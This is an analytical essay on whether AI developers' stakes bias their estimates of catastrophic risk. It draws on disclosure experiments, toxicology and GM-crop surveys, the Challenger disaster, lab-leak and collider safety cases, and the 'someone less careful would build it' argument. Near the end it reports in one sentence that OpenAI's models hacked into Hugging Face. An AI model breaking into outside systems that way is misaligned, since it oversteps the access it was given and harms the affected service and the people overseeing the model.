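| Attribution of blame | Blame the victims | "Nobody should trust a chatbot's medical advice" |

*AI virtues* (Hagendorff, 2020) applies the concepts of moral disengagement and related biases to people who work on AI. It is a conceptual argument with no data of its own, so it can't show how common these biases are among them.

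Any of the quoted remarks could be accurate. One test for whether someone is making excuses is whether they accept the same argument from a competitor. If staff at every frontier AI company justify their work by saying that their company is the most careful, most of them are wrong, because at most one company can be the most careful.

### Does it help to declare an interest?

If researchers say what shares they own when they write about risk, readers can make allowances, but they don't know how large an allowance to make. In the example with ten signals, they would need to know how much weight the researcher gave to the bad news, which she doesn't know herself.

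Disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had people estimate the value of the coins in a jar with help from better-informed advisers. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011) explain in *The Limits of Transparency* that these advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose this incentive, and that the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to compensate. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect people to discount their advice, or because they feel that giving a warning permits them to exaggerate.

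People can also feel awkward about rejecting advice once they know the adviser's interest, because a refusal looks like an accusation. In another experiment that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, people chose between two dice games, one with prizes worth more than twice as much on average. Some advisers gained only if people chose the worse game. When these advisers recommended it, 81% of people followed the advice if the adviser had disclosed this interest, compared with 52% if not, even though those who were told trusted the advice less. People were much less likely to follow the advice if they learned of the conflict privately from somebody else.

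Disclosure works better in some conditions. Loewenstein and colleagues report that people gave less weight to biased advice when they received unbiased advice at the same time and knew which was which. Sah and Loewenstein found in *Nothing to Declare* that advisers may also give up an interest they would otherwise have to declare. Evidence from medicine is mixed. According to *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, prescriptions of several kinds of drug fell in Massachusetts after the state made payments to doctors public, but a federal disclosure law had little effect on average payments and led drug companies to pay more to fewer doctors.

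For AI, this suggests that a disclosure such as "I own shares in the company" is most useful next to an assessment of the same model by someone who owns none. On its own, the disclosure may reassure readers that the writer is honest without making the estimate more accurate.

### Does the explanation fit any answer?

Critics object that self-interest can explain any estimate, so it gives no reason to trust one estimate over another. If an engineer at OpenAI gives a low figure, she could be protecting the value of her shares. If she gives a high one, she could be advertising how powerful her product is. Someone at a safety nonprofit who gives a high figure could be protecting his funding, since few donors would pay for work on a small risk.

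The critics are right that campaigners and safety researchers also have a stake. Alarm brings them attention, donations and influence, and a person who has spent twenty years warning about extinction would find it painful to conclude that the risk was small. The high estimates from MIRI staff in Bensinger's 2021 survey could reflect motivated reasoning, good evidence or a selection effect, and the survey can't distinguish among them.

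Safety researchers and AI company engineers don't have the same things at stake. A safety researcher with good technical skills who stopped worrying about AI could probably find better-paid work at an AI company, so money gives him little reason to keep his estimate high. But he might lose his sense of purpose and the respect of his friends. A company engineer who started to worry could lose those things and her unvested shares. The bias is therefore plausibly larger on the company side, but this doesn't prove that it is, because people may care more about their friends' respect than about money.

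Having a stake in a claim also doesn't make the claim false. If an engineer with a million dollars in shares says her safeguard works and a campaigner who needs donations says it doesn't, either could be right, and somebody still has to test the safeguard.

The theory of motivated reasoning makes some testable predictions, mostly about how people judge their own work. It predicts that company staff will rate the risk their employer adds lower than equally well-informed outsiders do, and that campaigners will overestimate how much their own campaigns reduce the danger. Neither prediction is about the risk from the field as a whole, so an engineer's estimate of that risk, whether high or low, wouldn't count for or against the theory.

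### How to test it on AI researchers

Researchers could test directly whether a stake distorts developers' judgement by adapting the experiment on auditors. Developers would read several detailed safety evaluations of hypothetical models and decide whether each model was ready for release. Half would read that the models belonged to their own employer, and half that they belonged to a rival. If a stake distorts judgement, developers judging their employer's models should approve more releases on the same evidence. If the effect were as large as it was for the auditors, a study with about 230 developers and five evaluations each would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting it.

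Developers might approve more of their own employer's models because they know about safeguards that the evaluations leave out. To reduce this problem, the evaluations could describe the safeguards in full and tell readers to assume there are no others.

A different version of the test could include safety campaigners. Kunda describes an experiment in which supporters and opponents of capital punishment read two studies with opposite conclusions, and each group found more fault with the methods of the study it disagreed with. Company staff and campaigners could likewise read two AI evaluations that used identical methods, one alarming and one reassuring. If only the company staff were more critical of the unwelcome result, that would be evidence that they were more biased. But both groups could be relying on what they already believed about AI, so this version would provide weaker evidence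 about motives than one that assigns the employer at random.

Researchers could also test whether people with more equity give lower estimates of their employer's marginal risk. A simple comparison would be misleading, since employees who believe in a company are more likely to keep its shares. It would be better to compare people whom the same company hired for similar jobs shortly before and shortly after a jump in its valuation. The earlier group would have much more valuable shares, mostly through luck. If their risk estimates were no lower than the later group's, money would probably not be the main source of any bias.

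People who move between rival companies would provide a further test. If a stake in a company's work lowers estimates of its risk, someone who leaves OpenAI for Anthropic should start to see less risk in Anthropic's work and more in OpenAI's. As in a study of people who leave universities for companies, researchers would need to collect estimates before anyone applied and compare those who moved with people who lost their offer to a hiring freeze.

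## How have experts in other fields judged the risks of their own work?

Toxicologists, crop scientists and rocket engineers have also had to judge the risks of work in which they had a stake. Experts whose employers sold a product generally saw less risk in it than other experts did, though it is rarely clear how much of the difference was due to bias. These fields also have evidence that AI doesn't yet have. For example, NASA's engineers and managers estimated the risk of failure for the same spacecraft, which then flew often enough to show whose estimates were closer.

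### Toxicologists

For a 1992 paper, Nancy Kraus, Torbjörn Malmfors and Paul Slovic surveyed 170 members of the US Society of Toxicology. *Intuitive Toxicology*, a shorter version of the paper, reports that toxicologists who worked for industry saw chemicals as more benign than those in universities and government did. Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues then repeated the survey with 150 toxicologists in Canada for *Intuitive Toxicology II*, and with 312 in Britain for *Evaluating Chemical Risks* (1996).

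In all three surveys, respondents said whether a study showing that a chemical causes cancer in animals makes it reasonably sure that the chemical will cause cancer in humans. These are the shares who agreed:

| Country | Industry | Universities | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22.0% | 48.9% | 52.7% |
| Canada | 42.1% | 58.3% | 56.4% |
| Britain | 29.7% | 39.3% | 35.2% |

Judging from the percentages, about 68 respondents to the American survey worked in industry and 47 in universities, so the 27-point gap has a margin of error of about 17 points. The gaps in Canada (16 points) and Britain (10 points) are smaller than their margins of error, about 20 and 13 points. The average gap across the three surveys, giving more weight to the more precise ones, is about 16 points, plus or minus 9.

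The surveys also included a more general question about whether an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's. Industry toxicologists were no more sceptical than academics on this question. In Canada, 68% of them agreed, compared with 72% of academics, and in Britain 52% agreed, compared with 37% of academics. But their agreement dropped more than academics' did when the question was about a test that had found cancer. Among industry toxicologists, agreement was 26 points lower on the cancer question than on the general one in Canada, and 22 points lower in Britain. Among academics, it was 13 points lower in Canada and 2 points higher in Britain.

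Motivated reasoning would produce this pattern, but there is also a scientific reason to trust animal tests in general and doubt the ones that find cancer. Cancer tests often use very large doses, and 86% of all the British toxicologists thought these tests overestimate the risk to humans because some effects occur only at high doses. Industry toxicologists did more testing than academics, so they may have seen more false alarms. A better test of bias would be to ask them about chemicals their own employer makes and similar chemicals it doesn't.

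Some of the British answers have little to do with self-interest. Academics were also much more likely than industry staff to rate alcohol and suntanning as moderate or high risks, and few toxicologists work for companies that profit from either. Gender can't explain much of the gap. Women gave higher ratings than men for 27 of the 29 hazards and made up 38% of the academics but 23% of the industry staff, yet even a 20-point difference between men and women would add only 3 points to the gap. It seems more likely that cautious people of both sexes tend to prefer universities.

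### Crop scientists

A smaller study found a much sharper split. For *Scientists' Perspectives on the Deliberate Release of GM Crops*, Kvakkestad, Gillund and colleagues (2007) interviewed 62 Scandinavian scientists about genetically modified (GM) crops. Each scientist ranked 36 statements from strongest agreement to strongest disagreement, and most of the results fitted one of two patterns. Some scientists stressed that nobody can predict how GM crops will affect the environment, while others stressed that the crops are useful and pose no unique risks.

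| Group | Scientists with the favourable view |
|---|---|
| Employees of GM companies | 11 of 11 |
| University staff | 14 of 35 |
| Staff of an independent research foundation | 0 of 6 |
| Employees of a conventional plant-breeding company | 0 of 4 |
| Anyone with GM industry funding | 16 of 17 |
| Anyone without it | 9 of 39 |

Much of this reflects the scientists' training. None of the 13 ecologists held the favourable view, compared with 22 of the 30 molecular biologists, whose field produced the technology. Among the molecular biologists, 15 of the 16 with industry funding held it, as did 7 of the 14 without such funding.

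Most of that apparent effect of funding comes from where people worked. Ten of the 16 with industry funding were employees of GM companies, and four of the 14 without it studied GM risks at the foundation. Among molecular biologists at universities, 5 of the 6 with industry funding and 7 of the 10 without it held the favourable view, a gap too small to mean anything in a group of 16. So working for a GM company may predict a favourable view more reliably than having a grant from one. Kvakkestad and colleagues couldn't tell whether these organisations recruited people who already agreed with them or changed people's minds. The foundation's staff were as unanimous against the favourable view as the companies' staff were for it, so if workplaces do change minds, they can probably do so in both directions.

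The two groups of scientists seldom contradicted each other. The worried group agreed most strongly with the statement that ecosystems are too complex for anyone to predict the risks of biotechnology. The favourable group was close to neutral on that statement, but felt strongly that GM crops raise the same kinds of environmental issue as conventional ones. AI researchers who disagree about risk may also be focusing on different questions, and a survey that asks everyone for one probability would not show this.

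### Engineers and managers at NASA

Neither of these studies can show which group was right, but the American space shuttle programme comes closer. In January 1986, a rubber seal failed in one of the shuttle Challenger's booster rockets, and the shuttle broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the commission that investigated. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to its report, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher estimates, and management gave the very low ones. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

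Feynman also collected estimates of the chance that the main engines would cause a failure:

| Source | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Independent engineer who advised NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

The manufacturer's engineers, who presumably knew the engines best, put the risk about 33 times lower than the Marshall engineers did and at least 100 times lower than the independent engineer did. Technical knowledge evidently didn't guarantee a cautious estimate, which doesn't fit the usual moral of this story, that engineers knew the truth and managers ignored it. It is also unclear whether NASA's managers believed their own figure. Feynman thought they exaggerated the shuttle's reliability "to the point of fantasy", but left open whether they did so for an audience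 inside NASA or outside it.

The shuttle flew 135 times before it retired in 2011, and two of those flights ended in disaster. If the risk had been 1 in 100 on each flight, the chance of at least two disasters would have been about 39%. If it had been 1 in 100,000, the chance would have been about one in a million. The engineers who said 1 in 100 were close, and management was wrong by a factor of about 1,000. The flight record is weaker evidence about the main engines, but they never caused the loss of a shuttle, so the independent engineer may have been too pessimistic.

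NASA reached its low figure partly by treating each safe return as evidence of safety. Hot gas had eroded O-rings on earlier flights, although they were not meant to erode at all. On one flight the erosion went a third of the way to the depth at which a ring had failed in a test, and officials described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor, because the beam should not have cracked. NASA also relaxed its standard for engine failure. The US aviation regulator counts a cracked turbine blade as a failure, but NASA came to count only a completely broken blade, and by that definition no engine had ever failed.

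A short run of successes is weak evidence in any case. If each flight has a probability p of disaster, the chance of n safe flights in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives a rough upper limit on the risk:

p ≈ 3/n

Before Challenger's last flight, the shuttle had flown safely 24 times, so by this rule the risk could still have been as high as about 1 in 8. In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin (2011) of NASA reconstructed the risk at different points in the programme and found that it barely fell over the first 25 flights. It fell substantially only after engineers had learned from disasters what was wrong.

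AI companies may not have the same divide between staff and management. Samuel Marks of Anthropic has said more senior employees are generally more worried, the opposite of what Feynman found. The more useful lesson for AI is to ask several groups for separate estimates, including people who know the system but didn't build it.

### The ferret influenza dispute

In 2011, virologists disagreed with outside critics about an experiment that some people feared could start a pandemic. H5N1 is a bird flu that has killed about half the people with confirmed infections but doesn't spread easily between humans. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin and Tokyo, altered the virus to study how it might start spreading between mammals. According to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*, Fouchier's version could travel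 through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a model for human flu.

In *Studies on influenza virus transmission between ferrets*, Fouchier (2015) defended the work's safety by describing the precautions in his own laboratory. He wrote that only trained staff could enter, that they worked in pairs when handling animals, and that they did all experiments in closed cabinets. They also wore protective masks and had been vaccinated against the unmodified virus.

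American laboratories working with the most dangerous pathogens reported no accidental viral infections between 2004 and 2010. In *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* (2015), the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the public health expert Thomas Inglesby pointed out that the true rate could still be as high as three divided by the number of laboratory-years observed, the same formula as for the shuttle. Accidental infections had occurred in high-security laboratories in Britain, China, Russia, Singapore and Taiwan, and laboratories in most countries under-report them.

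The two sides were partly answering different questions. Fouchier was describing the risk from his own work, and his laboratory was quite plausibly safer than average. The critics were also worried about the combined risk from everyone who might do similar work, which could be high even if each laboratory was as careful as its virologists said. In *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*, Klotz and Sylvester (2014) note that 22 virologists had announced their interest in similar research on another bird flu, H7N9. If each laboratory had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a pandemic each year, 20 of them would together have a 2% chance of causing one within a decade.

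Fouchier's detailed knowledge of his safeguards is relevant, but it is mostly knowledge of how they should work. The laboratories that had accidents presumably had procedures too. A sensible estimate would start from the accident rate at similar laboratories and reduce it for each extra precaution, using evidence of how often it works in practice.

Interviews suggest that scientists find it easier to worry about other people's research than their own. For *Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy*, Nathan and Hyams (2022) interviewed 15 researchers, about half of whom worked on AI and half on biotechnology. Many said they strongly wanted to get on with interesting technical work. One senior AI researcher found policy "boring and distressing". When the interviewees discussed catastrophes, they often focused on a neighbouring field rather than their own.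 One researcher who was used to the safety norms for making DNA was "amazed" that protein design had no equivalent. Another recalled having to confront people who argued that a company would bear no responsibility if it sold smallpox DNA to a customer who then released the virus.

As a result, the people who could most easily change a technology pay little attention to its dangers, while those who do pay attention work in a neighboring field. But 15 interviews can't show how common this is, and Nathan and Hyams collected attitudes, not estimates of risk. Many interviewees also described themselves as unusual among their colleagues in caring about policy. They may have been right, or their colleagues may care more than they show.

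### Igniting the atmosphere

The physicists who built the first atomic bombs had to consider whether a test could kill everyone. In 1942, Edward Teller suggested that the heat of a nuclear explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If the fusion released enough energy to heat the surrounding air to the same temperature, the reaction could spread around the world. Hans Bethe worked on the problem and soon concluded that this would not happen.

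A fusion reaction can spread through the air only if it heats the air faster than the air loses energy, and very hot air loses energy quickly as radiation. In 1946, after the United States had exploded several atomic bombs, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller examined this risk in a report for the Los Alamos laboratory. They made assumptions that favoured ignition and still found that the energy losses exceeded the gains, but they recommended further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

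Manhattan Project scientists later disagreed about what they had concluded about the risk of a bomb igniting the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, told the writer Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the work if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculations had put it slightly lower. Hans Bethe insisted that there was never any such probability, because the calculations showed that ignition was impossible. The project was secret, so no independent physicist could check the argument before the first test.

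Bethe had a better reason to be accurate than most AI researchers, whose individual shares of the risk are tiny. Very few people could have found an error in the calculation, and if he had missed one, he could have died with everyone else.

The physicists were right about the atmosphere, but one correct answer is weak evidence of how reliable such calculations are. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes another calculation, by weapons designers at Los Alamos. In 1954 they expected the Castle Bravo bomb to release the energy of 4 to 8 million tonnes of TNT, but it released the energy of 15 million. The designers were experts in a mature science and knew that lives depended on their work, yet their model neglected the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen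 died.

### Particle colliders

Half a century later, physicists reviewed whether particle colliders could destroy the Earth. These machines smash particles together at close to the speed of light. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened in New York state in 2000, some people feared it might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical particle that could convert ordinary matter into more of itself. Later, the main worry about the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva was that it might create a black hole that swallowed the planet.

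Physicists' main reply was that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars we can see. The comparison is inexact because a strangelet made by a cosmic ray would probably be moving fast, while one made in a collider could be slow enough to interact with the Earth. One analysis that accounted for this difference, and was a key part of RHIC's safety case, put the risk below 2 in a billion per year.

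It took about 30 steps to reach that figure. Ord and colleagues point out that if each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, which is more than a million times the estimated risk. In 2005, when RHIC had already been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in the safety case. The Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be alive to observe the alternative. They corrected for this using evidence about when planets formed, and put the risk from colliders below one in a trillion per year, so the experts' conclusion held despite the flaw they had missed.

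Four of the five members of the 2008 LHC review were physicists at CERN, the laboratory that runs the machine, so the builders were largely assessing their own work. The supporting analysis by Steven Giddings and CERN's Michelangelo Mangano was stronger than the RHIC one because it didn't rely on a single argument. They argued first that any tiny black hole would quickly evaporate. If it didn't, it would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced such black holes that got stuck inside the Earth. If it neither evaporated nor kept its charge, either it would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume the planet, or black holes like it would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

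### When the safety argument may be wrong

Giddings and Mangano did not publish a probability of disaster, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano mentioned a figure of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford. A number that small can only describe the risk if the argument behind it is correct, and Ord and colleagues show how to account for the chance that it is wrong.

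Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the safety argument is sound. The catastrophe can happen either when the argument is sound or when it isn't, so its probability is the sum of the two:

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

By the definition of conditional probability, this equals

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

A safety report gives only P(X | A). Suppose this is one in a billion, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also 1 in 1,000. Then

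P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁶

The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the reported risk. Almost all of it comes from the second term, so replacing one in a billion with Mangano's 10⁻⁴⁰ would make practically no difference. Reducing the estimate further requires checking the argument or finding an independent one.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not an especially pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Physics papers may be more reliable than medical ones, but many errors never lead to a retraction.

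The weaker number is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. Readers who find an argument worthless should return to roughly what they believed before they read it. A physicist who already put the chance of a collider destroying the Earth at one in a million would get a total of about 2 in a billion, close to the reported figure. Ord and colleagues think a low value for this chance needs a substantial argument of its own. They are right that somebody should supply one, but 1 in 1,000 also seems high for a machine whose collisions resemble those cosmic rays cause.

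They also consider the objection that their reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is safe. They reply that a dropped pencil has no plausible way to destroy the world, so dropping it is no more likely to cause a disaster than not dropping it. A collider and a nuclear bomb are different because physicists could describe in advance how each might cause a disaster, even if they went on to rule it out.

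### What AI lacks

Researchers can also describe ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe, but they have much less evidence with which to rule them out. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that AI and Challenger differ only in degree in this respect, because Challenger's engineers also lacked large statistical trials and relied on expert judgement. That is true, but the difference is large. The engineers had data from nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, of which 121 had failed, and from about 250,000 seconds of running the shuttle's main engines. Even so, risk estimates within the programme differed by a factor of 1,000.

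AI developers have plenty of data on small failures, such as false answers and faulty code, but this data may be of little use for predicting a catastrophe with different causes. A safe record is also weaker evidence of safety when the product keeps changing. The 3/n rule applies only if every trial carries the same risk, and a new model may be able to do things that none of its predecessors could.

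The physicists had an advantage over AI researchers because they could rely on theory that others had tested. Bethe could use it to compare the energy that fusion released with the energy that the air lost. No accepted theory predicts what an AI model will do in untested circumstances. AI researchers also have no equivalent of the cosmic-ray argument, because there is no long record of superhuman AI existing safely anywhere.

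The formula for flawed arguments still applies, and the lack of theory makes it more important when a company says that a model's risk is very low. Suppose a company estimates a 1 in 100,000 chance that a new model causes a catastrophe. If there is a 1 in 10 chance that the analysis is flawed, and a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe if it is, the total risk is about 1 in 1,000, or 100 times the company's estimate. The objection about colliders is also weaker here. Many AI researchers think advanced AI has at least a few per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, so they can't assume that a powerful new model would almost certainly be harmless if its safety analysis were worthless.

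The formula can also lower an estimate. If someone's argument implies a 95% chance of extinction, but they see a 20% chance that the argument is wrong and would put the risk at 10% in that case, their overall estimate should be 78%. For the more common estimates of around 10%, allowing for flaws in the argument could raise or lower the figure.

AI companies can copy the layered approach of the LHC analysis. A company might argue that its model can't help anyone make a biological weapon, that safeguards would stop it if it could, and that staff would notice and intervene if the safeguards failed. If each argument has a 1 in 10 chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 1 in 1,000. But if they all rely on the same test results, a single fault in the tests could make all three wrong, and that chance could be as high as 1 in 10.

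## Is the work justified if someone less careful would do it anyway?

People who think powerful AI is dangerous can still defend building it by arguing that someone less careful would otherwise build it first. This is probably the most important reason that worried staff at frontier AI companies give for staying. If they are right, even very risky work can make the world safer, so a high estimate of the danger is not an objection to it. But the argument depends on how much riskier the company's rivals are, and its own staff are badly placed to judge that fairly.

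### The argument and who makes it

The argument has four steps:

1. Powerful AI is coming whether or not we build it.
2. If we don't build it, the people who do will be less careful.
3. By taking part, we can lead the field, set its norms, or do safety research that requires the best models.
4. So our taking part makes a catastrophe less likely.

Sam Altman made a version of this argument before OpenAI existed. In a May 2015 email to Elon Musk, made public during a lawsuit between them, Altman wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Dario Amodei later left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains the thinking behind that decision. He argues that a careful company could have negative marginal risk, meaning that the overall risk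 from AI would be lower than if the company didn't exist.

Samuel Marks and Jacob Coxon both said that companies keep building AI partly because they believe less careful rivals would build it anyway. According to Nolan, Coxon's former colleagues at Anthropic thought they had the best chance of working out how to build very powerful AI safely.

In other versions of this argument, the rival is a foreign government. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". In January, Amodei (2026) had argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* that authoritarian countries would keep going even if every company in the democratic world stopped. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has said he worries more about "an untrustworthy actor having the super strong AI", whether a hostile government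 or a company, according to statements collected by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology.

Some researchers may accept only the first step of the argument, that the technology is coming anyway. The journalist Jasmine Sun, who interviewed staff at frontier companies off the record, told Qureshi in June 2026 that their motives included techno-determinism, the belief that technology will develop in much the same way whatever anyone decides. But the first step alone doesn't justify taking part, because a researcher also needs a reason to think the technology will go better with her help.

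### A worked example

Suppose there is a 20% chance of catastrophe if only the existing companies build advanced AI. A more careful company is thinking of joining them. It would have a 30% chance of leading the field, in which case the risk would be only 10%. Otherwise a rival would lead and the risk would still be 20%:

(0.3 × 10%) + (0.7 × 20%) = 17%

Joining seems to cut the risk by 3 percentage points, but a new competitor also gives the other companies a reason to hurry. If their haste adds more than 3 points, the careful company has increased the overall risk.

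Now suppose the company has misjudged its rivals, and the risk if one of them leads is really 12%. Then the risk is 12% without the company and (0.3 × 10%) + (0.7 × 12%) = 11.4% with it. The benefit has shrunk to 0.6 points, so a fifth as much extra haste is enough to cancel it. In general,

change in risk = a − q(r − s)

where q is the company's chance of leading, r is the risk if a rival leads, s is the risk if the company leads, and a is the risk that the extra haste adds. Only the gap between r and s matters, so the benefit would shrink just as much if the company were right about its rivals but its own risk were 18% instead of 10%.

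It's hard to estimate a for any real company. Amodei admits that being ahead "accelerates the field". He also thinks that if slowing down gained an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, developers could use the time to "greatly reduce the risk". If so, losing a year should increase the risk. If each year were worth 3 points, a company that brought those models forward by a year would cancel its whole benefit in the example. Anthropic may have brought them forward by much less than that, since its rivals had many other reasons to hurry.

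The formula also leaves out the possibility that the company's example makes its rivals more careful, which would be a benefit even if the company lost the race. If the rivals cut their own risk from 20% to 18%, that would be worth another 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 percentage points.

The argument puts no limit on how dangerous the company's own work can be. If rivals would bring a 20% risk of catastrophe, a company with a 19% risk could still claim to be improving matters, provided it didn't speed anyone up. If the rivals became more reckless, the company could too, and use the same defence.

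### Are the rivals really less careful?

Most people think they are better than most other people at many things, which psychologists call the better-than-average effect. In a study Ola Svenson published in 1981, students compared their driving with that of the others in their group, and 93% of the Americans and 69% of the Swedes put themselves in the more skilful half.

That study can't show which students were wrong, but Nicholas Epley and David Dunning could check the answers in an experiment they published in 2000. A few weeks before a charity flower sale at Cornell University, they asked students whether they would buy at least one daffodil and what share of their fellow students would. Eighty-three percent said they would buy one, but on average the students expected only 56% of the others to. In the end, 43% did. The students overestimated their own generosity much more than other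 people's.

If AI company staff are similar, they may be roughly right about how competitors will behave under pressure, and wrong to think that their own employer will behave much better. But predicting whether you will buy a flower has little in common with judging a safety programme, so this only suggests where the error might be.

Staff could overrate their own company even if they owned no shares in it. They know their colleagues' good intentions but know their rivals mostly through product launches and scandals. "Careful" is also vague. An engineer at OpenAI might think first of testing by outsiders, and one at Anthropic of research into how models work internally, so each could sincerely rank their own company first. But they can't both be right that the chance of catastrophe is lowest if their own company leads.

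For the argument to work, a company must be more careful than the companies it is likely to displace, though not necessarily the most careful of all. Suppose the risk would be 10% if company A led, 14% if B did and 18% if C did. If B is equally likely to displace A or C, it doesn't change the overall risk, because 14% is the average of 10% and 18%. B reduces the risk only if it is more likely to displace C. So B's staff can't justify their work just by pointing out that C is less careful.

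### What outside ratings show

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a partial check on these comparisons. A panel of seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The top grade, A+, is worth 4.3 points. "Existential safety" covers a company's strategy and research for preventing the worst outcomes.

| Company | Score | Overall grade | Existential safety |
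|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

Anthropic's staff can cite these scores as evidence that their rivals are less careful. Their case is good if the rival they displace is xAI, which scored two points lower. It is weaker if the rival is OpenAI, one of their closest competitors, which scored only 0.38 points lower and got the same grade on existential safety. OpenAI's staff would find it harder to claim that their company is the most careful, although it came first for risk assessment.

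The scores measure safety practices, and nobody knows how to convert them into a chance of catastrophe. A company with twice the score of another could be just as dangerous if its models are more capable. Ten of the 37 indicators are about sharing information, so secretive companies lose marks whatever they do in private. The evidence also stops several weeks before OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face.

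The institute organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and the panel of graders includes prominent critics of the industry, such as Stuart Russell and David Krueger. Their views might make them harsh on every company, but give them no obvious reason to prefer Anthropic to OpenAI, and the argument depends on the differences between companies.

### The version about China

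The ratings only partly support the idea that Chinese companies are less careful. All three Chinese companies scored far below the American leaders, but Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud scored higher than the American company xAI and the French company Mistral. The Future of Life Institute thinks the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflect regulation in China rather than the companies' own leadership, though companies are still being careful when the law requires it.

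People who worry about China are often worried about what an authoritarian government would do with powerful AI that worked perfectly. That is a serious concern, but it is a different harm from losing control of AI, where it matters much less which country built the system. Building quickly in the United States might make the first harm less likely and the second more likely.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks how a small lead in AI models would turn into military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. And if AI became powerful enough to outweigh these, he sees no reason to assume the United States would still control it. The second point is weaker than the first, since AI could be powerful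 enough to decide a war without being close to escaping its makers' control.

### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

Researchers can make the same argument about a single job, that someone else would do it if they didn't. Glover (1975) distinguished this claim, replaceability, from the claim that one person's contribution is too small to matter. The second claim is easier to answer, because a tiny share of a large risk can still matter. In the earlier example of a company with 1,000 researchers, each researcher's share came to 40,000 expected deaths. That calculation doesn't answer a researcher who says the deaths would happen without her. Glover thought most people would be reluctant to take this excuse seriously, but that it is very hard to refute if we judge actions mainly by their consequences.

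A worker is replaceable when plenty of equally able people want the job and would do it in the same way. That may well be true of many ordinary engineering posts at AI companies, but it is much less plausible for leading researchers. Sun described talent as "incredibly scarce" and pointed to the salaries companies will pay. If a company offers someone $2 million a year more than the next candidate would cost, it presumably expects her to be worth at least that much more, which is evidence that she can't be replaced easily.

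A researcher's resignation can matter a lot even if someone else would do most of her work. If her work adds 40,000 expected deaths and her replacement would do 80% as much, resigning would reduce expected deaths by 8,000. The true figure also depends on where the replacement comes from, because hiring him from a rival would slow the rival down, and hiring him from a safety team would set back safety work.

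The argument that someone else would do the work anyway applies to good work as well as harmful work. A safety researcher who says that a company would have built its models without her should ask whether it would also have hired someone else to make them safe. She can't take credit for her safety research but discount her contribution to the product unless she has reason to think she is harder to replace as a safety researcher than as a contributor to the product. That may be true if few people are qualified to do her kind of safety research.

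The excuse can also be true for each person but false for the group. Suppose a project needs 100 specialists and 150 qualified people would take the job. One person's refusal would have no effect. If 80 of them have doubts but take the job anyway because refusing alone would change nothing, the project has all the staff it needs. If all 80 refused, only 70 specialists would be left and the project would have to slow down. The 80 could coordinate through a conditional pledge, in which each promises to refuse if at least 60 others promise the same.

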